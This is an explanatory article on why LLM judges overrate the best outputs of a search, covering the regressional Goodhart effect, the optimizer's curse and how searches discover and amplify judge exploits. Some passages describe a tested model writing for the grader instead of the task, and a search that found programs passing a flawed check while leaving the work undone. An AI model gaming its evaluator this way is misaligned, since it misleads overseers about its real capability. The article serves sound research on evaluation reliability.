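# Regressional and adversarial Goodhart as explanations of inflated judge scores

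## What is judge-score inflation, and what do "regressional" and "adversarial" mean here?

Judge-score inflation is the gap between the score an automated judge gives the output selected by a search and that output's true quality. It can arise whenever people use a language model to grade many outputs and keep the one with the highest score. It is a case of Goodhart's law, named for the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. "Regressional" and "adversarial" describe two of the ways this happens.

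The question matters most in tests of AI models for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator wants to know the most that a model can do on a harmful task, such as planning the production of a toxin. A single run with a single prompt is little evidence of that maximum, so the evaluator tries many configurations, with different prompts, different tools and more attempts at each. Some tasks can be checked automatically, as when a program is run against tests. A plan for making a toxin can't be, because the only full test would be to carry it out. The evaluator therefore gives the outputs to a judge, usually another language model with a grading instruction, which returns a number or a pass/fail verdict. The evaluator then uses the highest score as the estimate of what the model can do.

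The true value of an output is the quality that the judge's score is meant to estimate, and only a better and more expensive check, such as grading by experts, can establish it. The search budget, n, is the number of candidates that the evaluator generates and scores before picking one. In best-of-n search, the evaluator draws the candidates independently and picks the one with the highest score. In adaptive search, later candidates depend on earlier scores, as when a program keeps rewriting the prompts that scored well, or when reinforcement learning trains a model on the judge's scores.

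### What selection adds to a judge's bias

Inflation is the judge score of the selected result minus its true value. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use the word in much the same way for systems that rewrite their own instructions. They define a program's inflation as its score on the selection items, the small set of test items used to decide whether to keep it, minus its accuracy on items held out from that decision. They also track the overstatement of a gain, which is the final program's inflation minus the starting program's, because the starting program may already score too high or too low on the selection items before any selection.

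The same subtraction is needed for judge scores. Even if the evaluator grades a single output drawn at random (n = 1), a lenient judge will score it too high on average. This constant bias adds the same amount to the score of the winner of a search over ten thousand candidates, and it doesn't affect which candidate wins.

Constant biases can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models graded practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and their average severity differed by up to 219 points. Their correlations with human grades all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so the usual agreement statistics did not reveal these differences. Calibrating the judges on essays with human grades removed the constant bias, shrinking one spurious 133-point decline to almost nothing, but did not remove each judge's disagreements about particular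 essays.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows both parts in an experiment where a small model answered grade-school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Before any training against those verdicts, the judge passed 72% of answers, but only 21% of all answers were correct. After training, it passed 94%, and 20% were correct. The gap grew from about 51 percentage points to 74, so more than two thirds of the final gap existed before optimisation began. Measuring only after training would lead someone to attribute the whole gap to training. The regressional and adversarial explanations compete to explain only the growth, so the gap measured at n = 1 has to be subtracted first.

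### The parts of a judge's error

It helps to write the score out. Let $S_{ir}$ be the score that the judge gives to output $i$ the $r$-th time it grades it:

$$S_{ir} = V_i + b + P_i + E_{ir}$$

Here $V_i$ is the true value of output $i$, and $b$ is the constant bias, the judge's average error over unselected outputs. The persistent error $P_i$ is the amount beyond $b$ by which the judge overrates output $i$, and it stays the same each time the same judge grades the same text. The per-call noise $E_{ir}$ changes from one grading to the next, mostly because language models sample their words at random. Since $b$ already includes the average error, $P$ and $E$ both average zero over unselected outputs.

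The winner's inflation is then $b + P + E$ for that output. At n = 1 its expected value is $b$. With more candidates, the winner tends to be an output on which $P$ and $E$ happen to be high, so their averages among winners rise above zero. This can happen without any change in the judge. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) makes the point about public rankings of language models, where each model's score is unbiased on its own and the sorting creates the bias.

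Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use nearly the same decomposition, with an offset for each prompt and an error that depends on the response. They show that the offset raises the winner's absolute overstatement but cancels out of any comparison between answers to one prompt. The cancellation requires a fixed prompt, which is easy to miss in capability testing. If the evaluator also searches over task prompts, and the judge is more lenient on some prompts than on others, the search can select for leniency, and the offset becomes part of $P$.

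Whether an error belongs to $P$ or $E$ also depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that repeating a judge with an unchanged grading instruction measures only the randomness of sampling. A deployment that always uses one phrasing keeps whatever error that phrasing introduces, while rewording the instruction at every call turns some of the persistent error into per-call noise. The two can't be separated with only one grading per output, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) has its judges grade everything three times.

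*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score responses to 29 questions in 50 repeated trials and found that 44.7% of the variance in scores arose within questions, from the judges' own randomness. The other 55.3%, the variance between questions, combines true differences in quality with the judges' persistent errors, and more repetitions can't separate the two. The paper attributes all of this variance to quality, which is too generous.

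Comparisons between judges give some idea of the persistent part. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, re-ran one judge ten times and compared three judges on the same samples. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of the same judge. Some of this variation is constant bias (on one metric, two of the judges averaged 0.898 and 0.823). But if judges still disagree steadily about particular outputs after those constant offsets are removed, at least one of them must have persistent error.

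Such a comparison can't detect errors that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that if you add any amount to an output's quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. No analysis of judge scores alone can therefore separate $V$ from an error common to every judge, so the true value has to come from a source other than the judges.

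Similar distinctions appear in the literature on human judgment. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein split the noise in professional judgments into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise, and *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies their terms to radiation oncology. One oncologist consistently outlines larger target volumes than a colleague does (level), responds in a particular way to certain tumour subtypes (pattern), and is less careful when tired (occasion). Pattern noise corresponds to persistent error, and occasion noise corresponds to per-call noise. Level noise is a difference between judges, so for an evaluator who uses one fixed judge it is part of $b$.

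### The four mechanisms of Goodhart's law

Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2017 that Goodhart's law covers at least four separate mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple models of several of them. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal $G$, can observe only a proxy $M$, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on $M$. In capability testing, the regulator is the evaluator, $G$ is true value and $M$ is the judge score.

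Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect proxy:

$$M = G + \text{normal}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

An output with a large $M$ probably has a large $G$, but it probably also has a large noise term, so its $G$ will predictably fall short of its $M$. (The mean $\mu$ corresponds to the constant bias.) Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, identify this mechanism with what decision theorists call the optimizer's curse, in which an unbiased estimate becomes biased once someone selects the option with the highest estimate. In this model, the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, including the region where the selected outputs lie.

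In extremal Goodhart something is. Selection pushes towards cases unlike the ones in which people observed the proxy to work, and there the old relation fails. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In *model insufficiency* the proxy was only ever an approximation:

$$M = G(s) + G'(s)$$

where $G'$ is an error that depends on the state $s$ and stays small over the range where people fitted the measure. A grading instruction that someone tuned on answers of ordinary length and format may behave like this when an answer is very long or very odd. In a *change of regime* the relation itself switches at some point $a$:

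$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{where } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{where } M > a \end{cases}$$

Their example is a wind gauge that consistently reads too low at speeds above its design range. Similarly, a judge might be accurate for scores up to about 80 but give nearly all its scores above 90 to outputs it has misread.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention in which the regulator acts on the proxy, or on something upstream of it, in a way that breaks the proxy's link with the goal. The simplest case is metric manipulation, such as a teacher altering grades without changing how much students have learned. An adaptive search that appends a confident summary to every answer, because answers with summaries scored well, also manipulates the metric if the summaries don't improve the answers.

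Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. The agent may know which metric the regulator will use and make its own selection beforehand, so that whatever the regulator selects also serves the agent's goals. The regulator may instead cause the problem by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the (possibly apocryphal) story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

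Demski and Garrabrant add that the mechanisms appear roughly in order as optimisation power increases, with regressional first and adversarial last. This is a rule of thumb about idealised optimisers, but a judge with a crude flaw can show extremal failure as early as the third sample.

### The dispute over "adversarial"

Under the original definitions, much of what people loosely call gaming a judge is not adversarial. For example, a best-of-n search over a fixed model might generate thousands of outputs, including one whose formatting leads the judge to misread it and award a near-perfect score. This is strictly extremal Goodhart, because the search happened to reach a region where the judge fails and nobody was aiming at the flaw.

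If the search is adaptive, a program may rewrite its prompts in response to the scores and settle on the same formatting. This looks like causal Goodhart by metric manipulation, or like a cobra effect if the rewriting program counts as an agent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports cases from prompt-optimisation loops in production, including mimicry of the judge's own phrasing. If the tested model itself infers that a grader will read its answer, and writes for the grader instead of doing the task, the case is adversarial in the narrow sense, because it involves an agent with its own purpose. The evaluator may see an identical transcript in all these cases.

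In the narrow case, a model that plays to the grader can do so on every attempt, including the first. Much of the resulting inflation is then part of the constant bias and barely grows with n. Inflation that grows with the search budget is therefore evidence about the effect of selection, but it isn't a reliable test of intent.

Demski and Garrabrant loosen the definition somewhat. They argue that a large and sufficiently rich search space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies, so a search can turn up an adversary that nobody put there. This is plausible for searches over programs or trained models, but it is a stretch for searches over single pieces of text, which have no goals even though they can exploit a judge.

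Other writers have criticised the adversarial category itself. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to Garrabrant's original list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that its definition refers to agents, while "regressional" and "extremal" have statistical definitions. Its author later accepted both the mixed definitions and the category, but still thought the category needed subdividing. Manheim answered that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial mode as less clear than the others, and that his later work treats every failure among several agents as a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, goes further and treats adversarial Goodhart as a special case of an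 environment that has changed since the decision-maker learned how it worked.

The same reply also objects to the regressional category, and this objection is a strong one. If tall people are on average better at basketball, choosing by height remains sensible however tall the candidates are. Height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards, so it is hard to see what regularity collapsed. Similarly, in the simple noise model of a judge, the top-scoring output is still the best bet among the candidates, even though the evaluator reports too high a score for it. With a change of regime, the pick itself may be bad. Whether or not the milder problem is called "Goodhart", an evaluator whose job is to report how capable a model is has been misled in both cases.

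There is also disagreement about how to group the types of Goodhart. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim groups regressional and extremal Goodhart together as mistakes of over-optimisation that need no adversary and that similar precautions should address. But for inflated judge scores, it is more useful to separate errors that a search can learn to reproduce from errors that it cannot. From here on, the regressional explanation is that inflation comes from selecting lucky errors, which are unrelated to true value and which the search cannot learn. The adversarial explanation is that inflation comes from the search reaching exploits. An exploit is a recurring feature of outputs that raises the judge score without raising true value, and that a search can find and repeat.

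This broad usage covers blind search that hits a flaw, adaptive search that settles on one, and a model that tailors its output to the grader. The word "adversarial" suggests intent where there may be none, so "adversarial in the narrow sense" will mark the cases with an agent that has its own aims. The broad usage is still useful in practice. Mateusz warns that a decision-maker who models adversarially selected error as only noise will probably choose measures that fail. For choosing measures, it matters little whether a person, a model or a sorting routine selected the error.

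Of the two error terms in the equation, per-call noise causes only regressional inflation, while persistent error can cause regressional or adversarial inflation. A judge may overrate one output every time because of an accidental combination of sentences that no other output shares. Grading it again will not remove the error, but the inflation is still regressional because a search has no shared feature to repeat. The overrating becomes an exploit only when it comes from a feature that other outputs can also have.

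### Judges with a mild taste

A judge may also have a mild, stable preference, which falls between a one-off accident and a glaring flaw. For example, several studies have found that language-model judges favour longer answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, describe a way to measure such a preference. They take 500 pairs of answers, pad the worse answer in each pair, and count how often the judge changes its verdict. They also send the original pair twice and count how often the verdict changes anyway. The difference between the two rates, which they call the excess, is the part that chance does not explain. In a separate test they pad the better answer, since a judge may also penalise padding as long-winded.

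A preference like this can act as noise or as an exploit, depending on how far the search can push the preferred feature. Suppose a judge adds one undeserved point for every 100 words, and a model's answers vary in length with a standard deviation of 200 words. In a best-of-n search over that model, length adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even an answer three standard deviations longer than average gains only 6 points, which is hard to distinguish from luck. An adaptive search that discovers the pattern and adds 2,000 words gains 20 points from the same judge. If the extra length also improves the answer, as a fuller plan sometimes does, only part of the gain is inflation.

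### A running example

One set of invented numbers makes it possible to compare the explanations. A judge scores outputs from 0 to 100. True value, persistent error and per-call noise are independent and follow normal distributions, with these parameters:

| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 40 | 8 | 64 |
| Persistent error | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Per-call noise | 0 | about 4.5 | 20 |
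| Total judge error | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| Judge score | 40 | 10 | 100 |

The judge has no constant bias. Its reliability, the share of score variance that comes from true value, is 64/100, or 0.64.

The exploit variant differs only in that 1 output in 1,000 contains an exploit. Such an output scores 95 but has a true value of 30, which is below average, so its score is inflated by 65 points. Across random outputs, exploits add only 0.065 points to the judge's average error, far too little to detect in an ordinary check of the judge at n = 1.

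## How much does a noisy but honest judge overrate the best result of a search?

An honest judge here is one with no constant bias and no exploits. With such a judge, a search over 1,000 outputs in the running example has an expected top score of about 72.4, and the winning output has an expected true value of about 60.7. The judge therefore overrates the winner by about 11.7 points on average, although it doesn't overrate outputs in general.

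### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a judge grades two outputs that both deserve exactly 50, and each grade is independently off by +5 or −5 with equal probability. A search that keeps the higher score reports 55 in three of the four possible combinations, and 45 only when both errors are negative. The average reported score is 52.5, even though each score is unbiased on its own, because selecting the higher score favors positive errors.

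The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler used a version of this example in their 2006 article on the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect is general. Let $w$ be the output with the highest score and $t$ the output with the highest true value. Then

$$S_w - V_w \;\ge\; S_w - V_t \;\ge\; S_t - V_t$$

The left inequality holds because no output has a higher true value than $t$, and the right one because no output has a higher score than $w$. The last term is the judge's error on $t$. That error averages zero because the true values alone determine which output $t$ is. The winner's expected inflation therefore can't be negative. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

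The size of the effect depends on the number of options and how much their true values differ. Smith and Winkler considered options with identical true values and independent normal estimates. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Identical true values are in a sense the worst case, because the ranking then reflects only error.

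When the options' true values differ, the best option often has the highest estimate and the curse weakens, though less quickly than the 2006 article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the wrong figures to a fault in their simulation. With three options spaced one standard deviation of the estimates apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. At two standard deviations apart, the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time, but the expected overestimate is still 0.21 standard deviations, not 0.05. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

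### The size of the inflation under normal noise

Suppose true values and errors are normal and independent, as in the running example. Let judge scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$, and let $\kappa_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws. A score is $\mu$ plus $\sigma_S$ times a standard normal draw, so the expected top score is

$$E[S_w] = \mu + \sigma_S \kappa_n$$

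The next step is to work out how much of the winner's lead over the average is real. For normal variables, the expected true value of an output with score $S$ lies on a straight line through the two means, with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(V,S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. The error is independent of true value, so the covariance is just the variance of true value, and the slope is the reliability $\rho$:

$$E[V \mid S] = \mu + \rho\,(S - \mu)$$

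This also holds for the winner. Once you know an output's own score, the scores of the other, independent outputs tell you nothing more about its true value. Substituting the expected top score gives

$$E[V_w] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma_S \kappa_n, \qquad \text{expected inflation} = (1-\rho)\,\sigma_S \kappa_n$$

Hu and Tang derive the same result for self-improving systems and point out that it is the breeder's equation from animal breeding. If a farmer breeds only from the cows with the highest milk yield, their daughters exceed the herd average by only a fraction of their mothers' lead, because part of that lead was luck.

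In the running example, $\mu = 40$, $\sigma_S = 10$ and $\rho = 0.64$. For $n = 1{,}000$, $\kappa_n$ is about 3.24, so the top score is 72.4, which is 32.4 points above the average. Of that lead, 64% (20.7 points) is real, so the winner's true value is 60.7. The remaining 11.7 points are inflation. Each kind of error contributes in proportion to its variance, with 6.5 points coming from per-call noise and 5.2 from persistent error.

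The best output among the 1,000 has an expected true value of 65.9 (40 plus 3.24 times the 8-point standard deviation of true value). The search usually selects a different output, yet the winner's judge score of 72.4 is 6.5 points above that value. An evaluator who takes 72.4 as the most the model can do therefore overestimates the best output in the pool as well as the winner.

If every output in the pool had the same true value and the errors still had a standard deviation of 6, the inflation would be 19.4 points. Variation in true value lowers it to 11.7 points because the top score then comes partly from a high true value, not just from a large error.

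People often replace $\kappa_n$ in the formula with the approximation $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which is too high at practical budgets. Hu and Tang note that it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 for four candidates, and still gives 3.72 instead of 3.24 for 1,000. The formula's linear relationship between score and expected true value also relies on the distributions being normal. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score may be almost entirely error.

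### Why the top score is still the best choice

The formula lowers the estimate of the winner's value, but it shrinks every score towards the same mean by the same proportion, so the order doesn't change. The output with the highest score therefore also has the highest expected true value. Hu and Tang prove this for candidates with independent errors and for candidates that share part of their error, since the shared part moves all their scores equally.

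The argument assumes that the evaluator knows nothing about the candidates except their scores, and that the judge is equally noisy on all of them. Capability testing often breaks the first assumption, because the outputs come from different prompts and tools. Suppose outputs average 50 under configuration A and 30 under configuration B, with a reliability of 0.64 within each. An output from A that scores 66 has an expected true value of 60.2. An output from B that scores 70 has an expected true value of only 55.6, because its score is further above its configuration's average, so the output from A is the better choice despite its lower score.

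The best available choice also need not be the best output. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measured how far judge errors set back a search over prompts. For each task, a language model compared answers from pairs of prompts, drawn from a set of 20 whose accuracy was known. The leader at any point was the prompt that had beaten the most rivals. When an oracle that always preferred the more accurate prompt replaced the judge, the search found the best prompt by round 4. With the real judge, the leader reached about rank 2 on a task about tracking shuffled objects but stayed between ranks 6 and 8 on a geometry task.

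On that geometry task, the judge did only slightly better than chance when the two prompts gave different answers. The leader was still better than a prompt picked at random, whose average rank would be 10.5. More rounds did not help much, which suggests the error was persistent. A stronger judge model made substantially fewer mistakes.

A further complication arises when the search must decide whether to replace something it already has. The top candidate can be the best of its batch and still be worse than the current version. For independent errors, Hu and Tang show that a loop should accept the top candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

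$$\tau^* = -\mu_\Delta \, \frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

where $\mu_\Delta$ is the average true effect of a proposed change, $s$ is the standard deviation of those true effects, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If changes make things worse by 5 points on average, with $s = 4$ and $e = 8$, the loop should reject any measured gain below 20 points. A loop that accepts every positive gain is using the right threshold only if proposed changes are neutral on average.

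In Hu and Tang's experiments, most changes were harmful. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace. In the extreme case where all changes are equally harmful, a loop that accepts changes based on a noisy judge's scores makes the instruction steadily worse, even though every accepted change looks like an improvement. Hu and Tang call this regressional Goodhart.

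Accepting a candidate only if it scores well is a form of selection, so it inflates accepted scores even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a change does harm equal to one standard deviation of the measurement error. It will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measurement will overstate its effect by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. Scores are inflated in the same way when an evaluator reports only results that pass a threshold.

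### Measurements on self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang tested this algebra in experiments without a judge. Small language models from the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, a model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set, which it reused throughout the run, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The tasks included sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77), and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). For each task, they held out 600 items that the loop never used for selection or feedback.

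Fixed rules compared every answer with a known correct one, so the noise came from the small number of test items. An instruction can do well on 16 items because those 16 happen to suit it. Its score on the selection set is its true accuracy plus an error that averages zero over all the sets the researchers might have drawn. The derivation above uses only the error's size, distribution and independence from true value, so it applies whether the error comes from a judge or from a sample of items.

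The two sources of error differ in what reduces them. Scoring an instruction again on the same 16 items gives almost the same result, so the error from the choice of items behaves like a judge's persistent error. Adding items reduces it, and using sixteen times as many cuts its standard deviation to a quarter. An evaluator who needs a score for one particular plan has no larger set of items to use.

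In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang ran eight loops of 20 generations for each combination of setting and selection-set size. The table gives the final instruction's average inflation, in percentage points, for loops that accepted every measured improvement.

| Model size and task | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
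| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the reported gain for the loops with 16 items was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Hu and Tang then subtracted the starting instruction's inflation and averaged over the later generations, which left 13.6 points of inflation with 16 items and 1.7 with 256.

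According to the formula, using 16 times as many items should cut the inflation by a factor of about 4 if the candidates hardly differ in true quality, and by a factor of about 16 if their true differences are much larger than the noise. In the table, it falls by factors between 4 and 13. This supports the formula only loosely, because the formula describes one selection from a fresh set, while these loops made up to 20 selections on the same items.

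In a more direct test, Hu and Tang looked at single selections. They ran separate loops in which they also scored every candidate on the held-out items, then randomly split those items into a small mock selection set and a remainder. They picked each generation's winner on the mock set and measured its lead over the generation's average on both sets. The lead on the remainder divided by the lead on the mock set is the real share of the measured lead, which in theory equals the reliability. With 16 items, the real share was between 1% and 51%, depending on the setting.

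Using the actual distribution of true effects, the predicted share differed from the observed share by 0.034 on average across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items. Assuming a normal distribution instead raised the error to 0.064 and overestimated reliability where the effects were heavy-tailed. Both versions took their inputs from the same data as the observed shares, so the close match is good evidence that the algebra describes selection correctly, but weak evidence that an evaluator could predict inflation in advance. When Hu and Tang estimated the share from scores a loop would have had at the time, the average error was 0.10.

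They also checked the model against ordinary loops, using estimates of the true effects from an earlier pilot. For changes accepted in the first generation with 16 items, the measured gain overstated the true one by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. Agreement was much worse within individual settings. The overstatement was 12.9 points on Banking77, against a predicted 7.0, and 1.9 points on TREC with the smaller model, against a predicted 5.9, though each figure comes from only a handful of changes.

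Changes accepted later, when the current instruction had already won on the same items, overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points the formula would give for a fresh set. A plausible reason is that a lucky error had already inflated the current instruction's score, and a challenger had to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

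Adaptive search can also produce more inflation than the formula predicts. Hu and Tang examined GEPA, a program that has a language model reflect on a prompt's failures to improve it, then returns the version with the best validation score. On TREC with 16 validation items, GEPA's scores implied an improvement of 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA also uses the validation scores to decide which versions enter its pool, so its candidates have already been selected once before the final choice. Inflation above the formula's prediction therefore doesn't by itself show that the search has found an exploit.

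### How much a judge's score changes on regrading

To apply the formula, an evaluator needs to know how large the judge's errors are. Per-call noise is the easier part to measure, because the judge only has to grade the same output again.

In *Rating Roulette* (2025), several language models graded the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, the most consistent judge gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when repeated ratings always match and 0 when they match no better than chance, was 0.563, below the usual standard of 0.8. The same model came close to 0.8 on one set of summaries. On another set, it was highly consistent about coherence but very inconsistent about fluency. Repeatability therefore depends on the judge, the task and the criterion, so an evaluator can't rely on a figure from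 somebody else's benchmark.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* also asked its two judges to choose between the same two answers 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The share was no more than about 5% for half of the questions but reached 56% for one, so a few close calls accounted for much of the noise. The trials shuffled the order of the answers, so some of these reversals reflect a preference for whichever came first.

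The same judges' numerical scores do not have that problem. Per-call noise made up 44.7% of the variance in those scores. If it made up that share in the running example, instead of 20%, and the total spread stayed the same, it alone would add 14.5 points to the winner's score in a search over 1,000 outputs. That figure is probably too high for most searches, because Abel Yagubyan, who ran the study, deliberately chose pairs of good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. When outputs hardly differ in quality, randomness makes up a large share of the variance.

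Averages are much steadier than individual scores. *MÖVE* graded 200 outputs per task ten times, and the 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, though that was still about the typical gap between neighbouring models in its ranking. A search that keeps a single output gets no benefit from averaging over 200, because it selects for the noise that averaging would cancel.

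A judge's scores can look perfectly repeatable because of how they were collected. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* first collected repeated gradings, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical, because the service that passed requests to the judges had stored the earlier replies and returned them again. Only the identifiers attached to the replies revealed this.

Real repeatability isn't evidence of accuracy either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes a pilot with 20 responses in which the judge gave the same scores in both runs. The resulting coefficient was 1.000, but a bad judge whose scores didn't change would also have got 1.000. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports repeatability separately from agreement with human ratings. If the judge in the running example had no per-call noise, its persistent error would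 still inflate the top score among 1,000 outputs by 5.8 points.

Some judge error also persists when an evaluator compares whole configurations by their average scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that a single judge's tendency to favour particular systems limits the reliability of these comparisons, however many test items the evaluator adds. When current judges scored MT-Bench answers from 0 to 5, reliability could not exceed 0.798. If the noise is normally distributed, about a fifth of the winning configuration's lead would be judge error even with unlimited items. Asking the judges to choose between two answers raised the limit to 0.986, although they favoured whichever answer came first.

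### Searches over near-copies

The formula assumes independent candidates, but many searches produce variants of one another, such as rewrites of a single prompt. Variants tend to share both their merits and the judge's errors about them. Whatever they share raises or lowers all their scores together, so it doesn't affect which one wins. In the example with two outputs that both deserve 50, suppose the two errors always have the same sign. The winning score is then 55 half the time and 45 half the time, which averages to the correct 50.

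If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, the expected top score becomes

$$E[S_w] = \mu + \sigma_S \sqrt{1-r}\;\kappa_n$$

The effective n is the number of independent candidates that would give the same expected top score. Suppose all 1,000 outputs in the running example are variants of one randomly chosen draft, and their scores have a correlation of 0.75. The square root of 1 − 0.75 is 0.5, so the expected lead falls from 32.4 points to 16.2, and the effective n is about 12.

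Whether a smaller lead means less inflation depends on what the variants share. In Hu and Tang's loops, the rewrites in a generation shared roughly half of their measurement error because the loop compared them all with the same current instruction on the same items. That shared error averages zero across fresh selection sets, so it doesn't add to the expected inflation.

A judge's per-call noise is new for every grading, so variants of one draft don't share it. Suppose the variants differ in true value with a variance of 4 and in persistent error with a variance of 1, while per-call noise keeps its full variance of 20. Their scores then have a variance of 25, which matches the correlation of 0.75, but the reliability within the family is 4/25, or 0.16. Of the winner's 16.2-point lead, 2.6 points are real and 13.6 are inflation, compared with 11.7 points of inflation from 1,000 independent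 outputs.

If the 1,000 candidates were exact copies of one text, each graded once, the highest score would still exceed the text's average score by 14.5 points, even though the search would not have improved the text.

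## How does a search come to exploit a judge's systematic errors?

A search comes to exploit a judge in two stages. In the first, discovery, it happens to produce an output with a feature that the judge wrongly rewards. In the second, amplification, it produces more outputs with that feature because the first one scored highly. Only amplification requires an adaptive search. Neither stage requires a person or a model to know about the judge's flaw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that keeping the high-scoring outputs can be enough.

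### Discovery

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's outputs contain an exploit. A single output lacks it with probability $1-p$, so the probability that a search over $n$ independent outputs finds at least one is

$$P(\text{discovery}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

In the exploit variant of the running example, $p$ is 1 in 1,000. The chance of finding an exploit is then 9.5% in a search over 100 outputs, 63% over 1,000, and 95% over 3,000. A search typically finds its first exploit after about $1/p$ outputs. In this example, a search that finds an exploit also selects it, because exploits score 95 and the best of 1,000 ordinary outputs scores about 72.4.

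An evaluator might check the judge against experts on a random sample of 100 outputs before searching over 3,000. By the same formula, the sample has a 90.5% chance of containing no exploit, so the evaluator will probably approve the judge and then select an exploit in the search.

The frequency $p$ depends on the model, the prompt, and the judge. If a new prompt makes the exploit ten times as common, the search needs a tenth of the budget to find it. An evaluator who tries many prompts and tools may find a configuration where the exploit is common, even if it is very rare under the original one.

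Wahi calculates a small example with five possible outputs. The two rarest have a combined probability of 4% and receive the two highest scores, although their true values are only 0.40 and 0.10. As n grows, the selected output's expected true value rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 at n = 8, then falls towards 0.10 as the overrated outputs become likely to appear. If the judge's largest error instead concerns the most common output, which has a probability of 50%, a few samples will usually include it, so selection lowers true value from the start.

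Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, report a real discovery that depended on the search budget. They studied evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes programs, a grader scores them, and the model revises the ones that scored well. One task was to schedule 100 transactions to finish as quickly as possible. The grader was ordinary code, not a language model, and its validity check did not confirm that a program had scheduled every transaction.

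With the AdaEvolve method, 2 of 40 independent runs found programs that left nearly all the work undone. The best of these scored about four times as high as any earlier result. According to Oved and colleagues, papers in this field usually report one run, and sometimes up to three. One run picked at random from the 40 had a 5% chance of containing this exploit, and three runs had about a 15% chance. The researchers could find the exact omission because the grader was a short piece of code, but a language-model judge has no equivalent line of code to inspect.

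### Amplification

Suppose an adaptive search scores 100 candidates in each round, keeps the best 10, and generates 10 offspring from each. A candidate with the exploit is always kept unless others with the exploit fill all 10 places, and 80% of its offspring inherit the exploit.

| Round | Carriers among 100 candidates | Carriers among the best 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 |
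| 4 | 80 | 10 |

The first carrier has 10 offspring, 8 of which inherit the exploit. Those 8 have 80 offspring, of which 64 inherit it. Carriers then fill all ten places, so 80 of the next 100 candidates carry the exploit. The share stays at 80% after that because a fifth of the offspring lose the exploit in every round. The four rounds starting with the first carrier's produce 153 carriers among 400 candidates. Blind sampling with an exploit frequency of 1 in 1,000 would produce 0.4 carriers on average.

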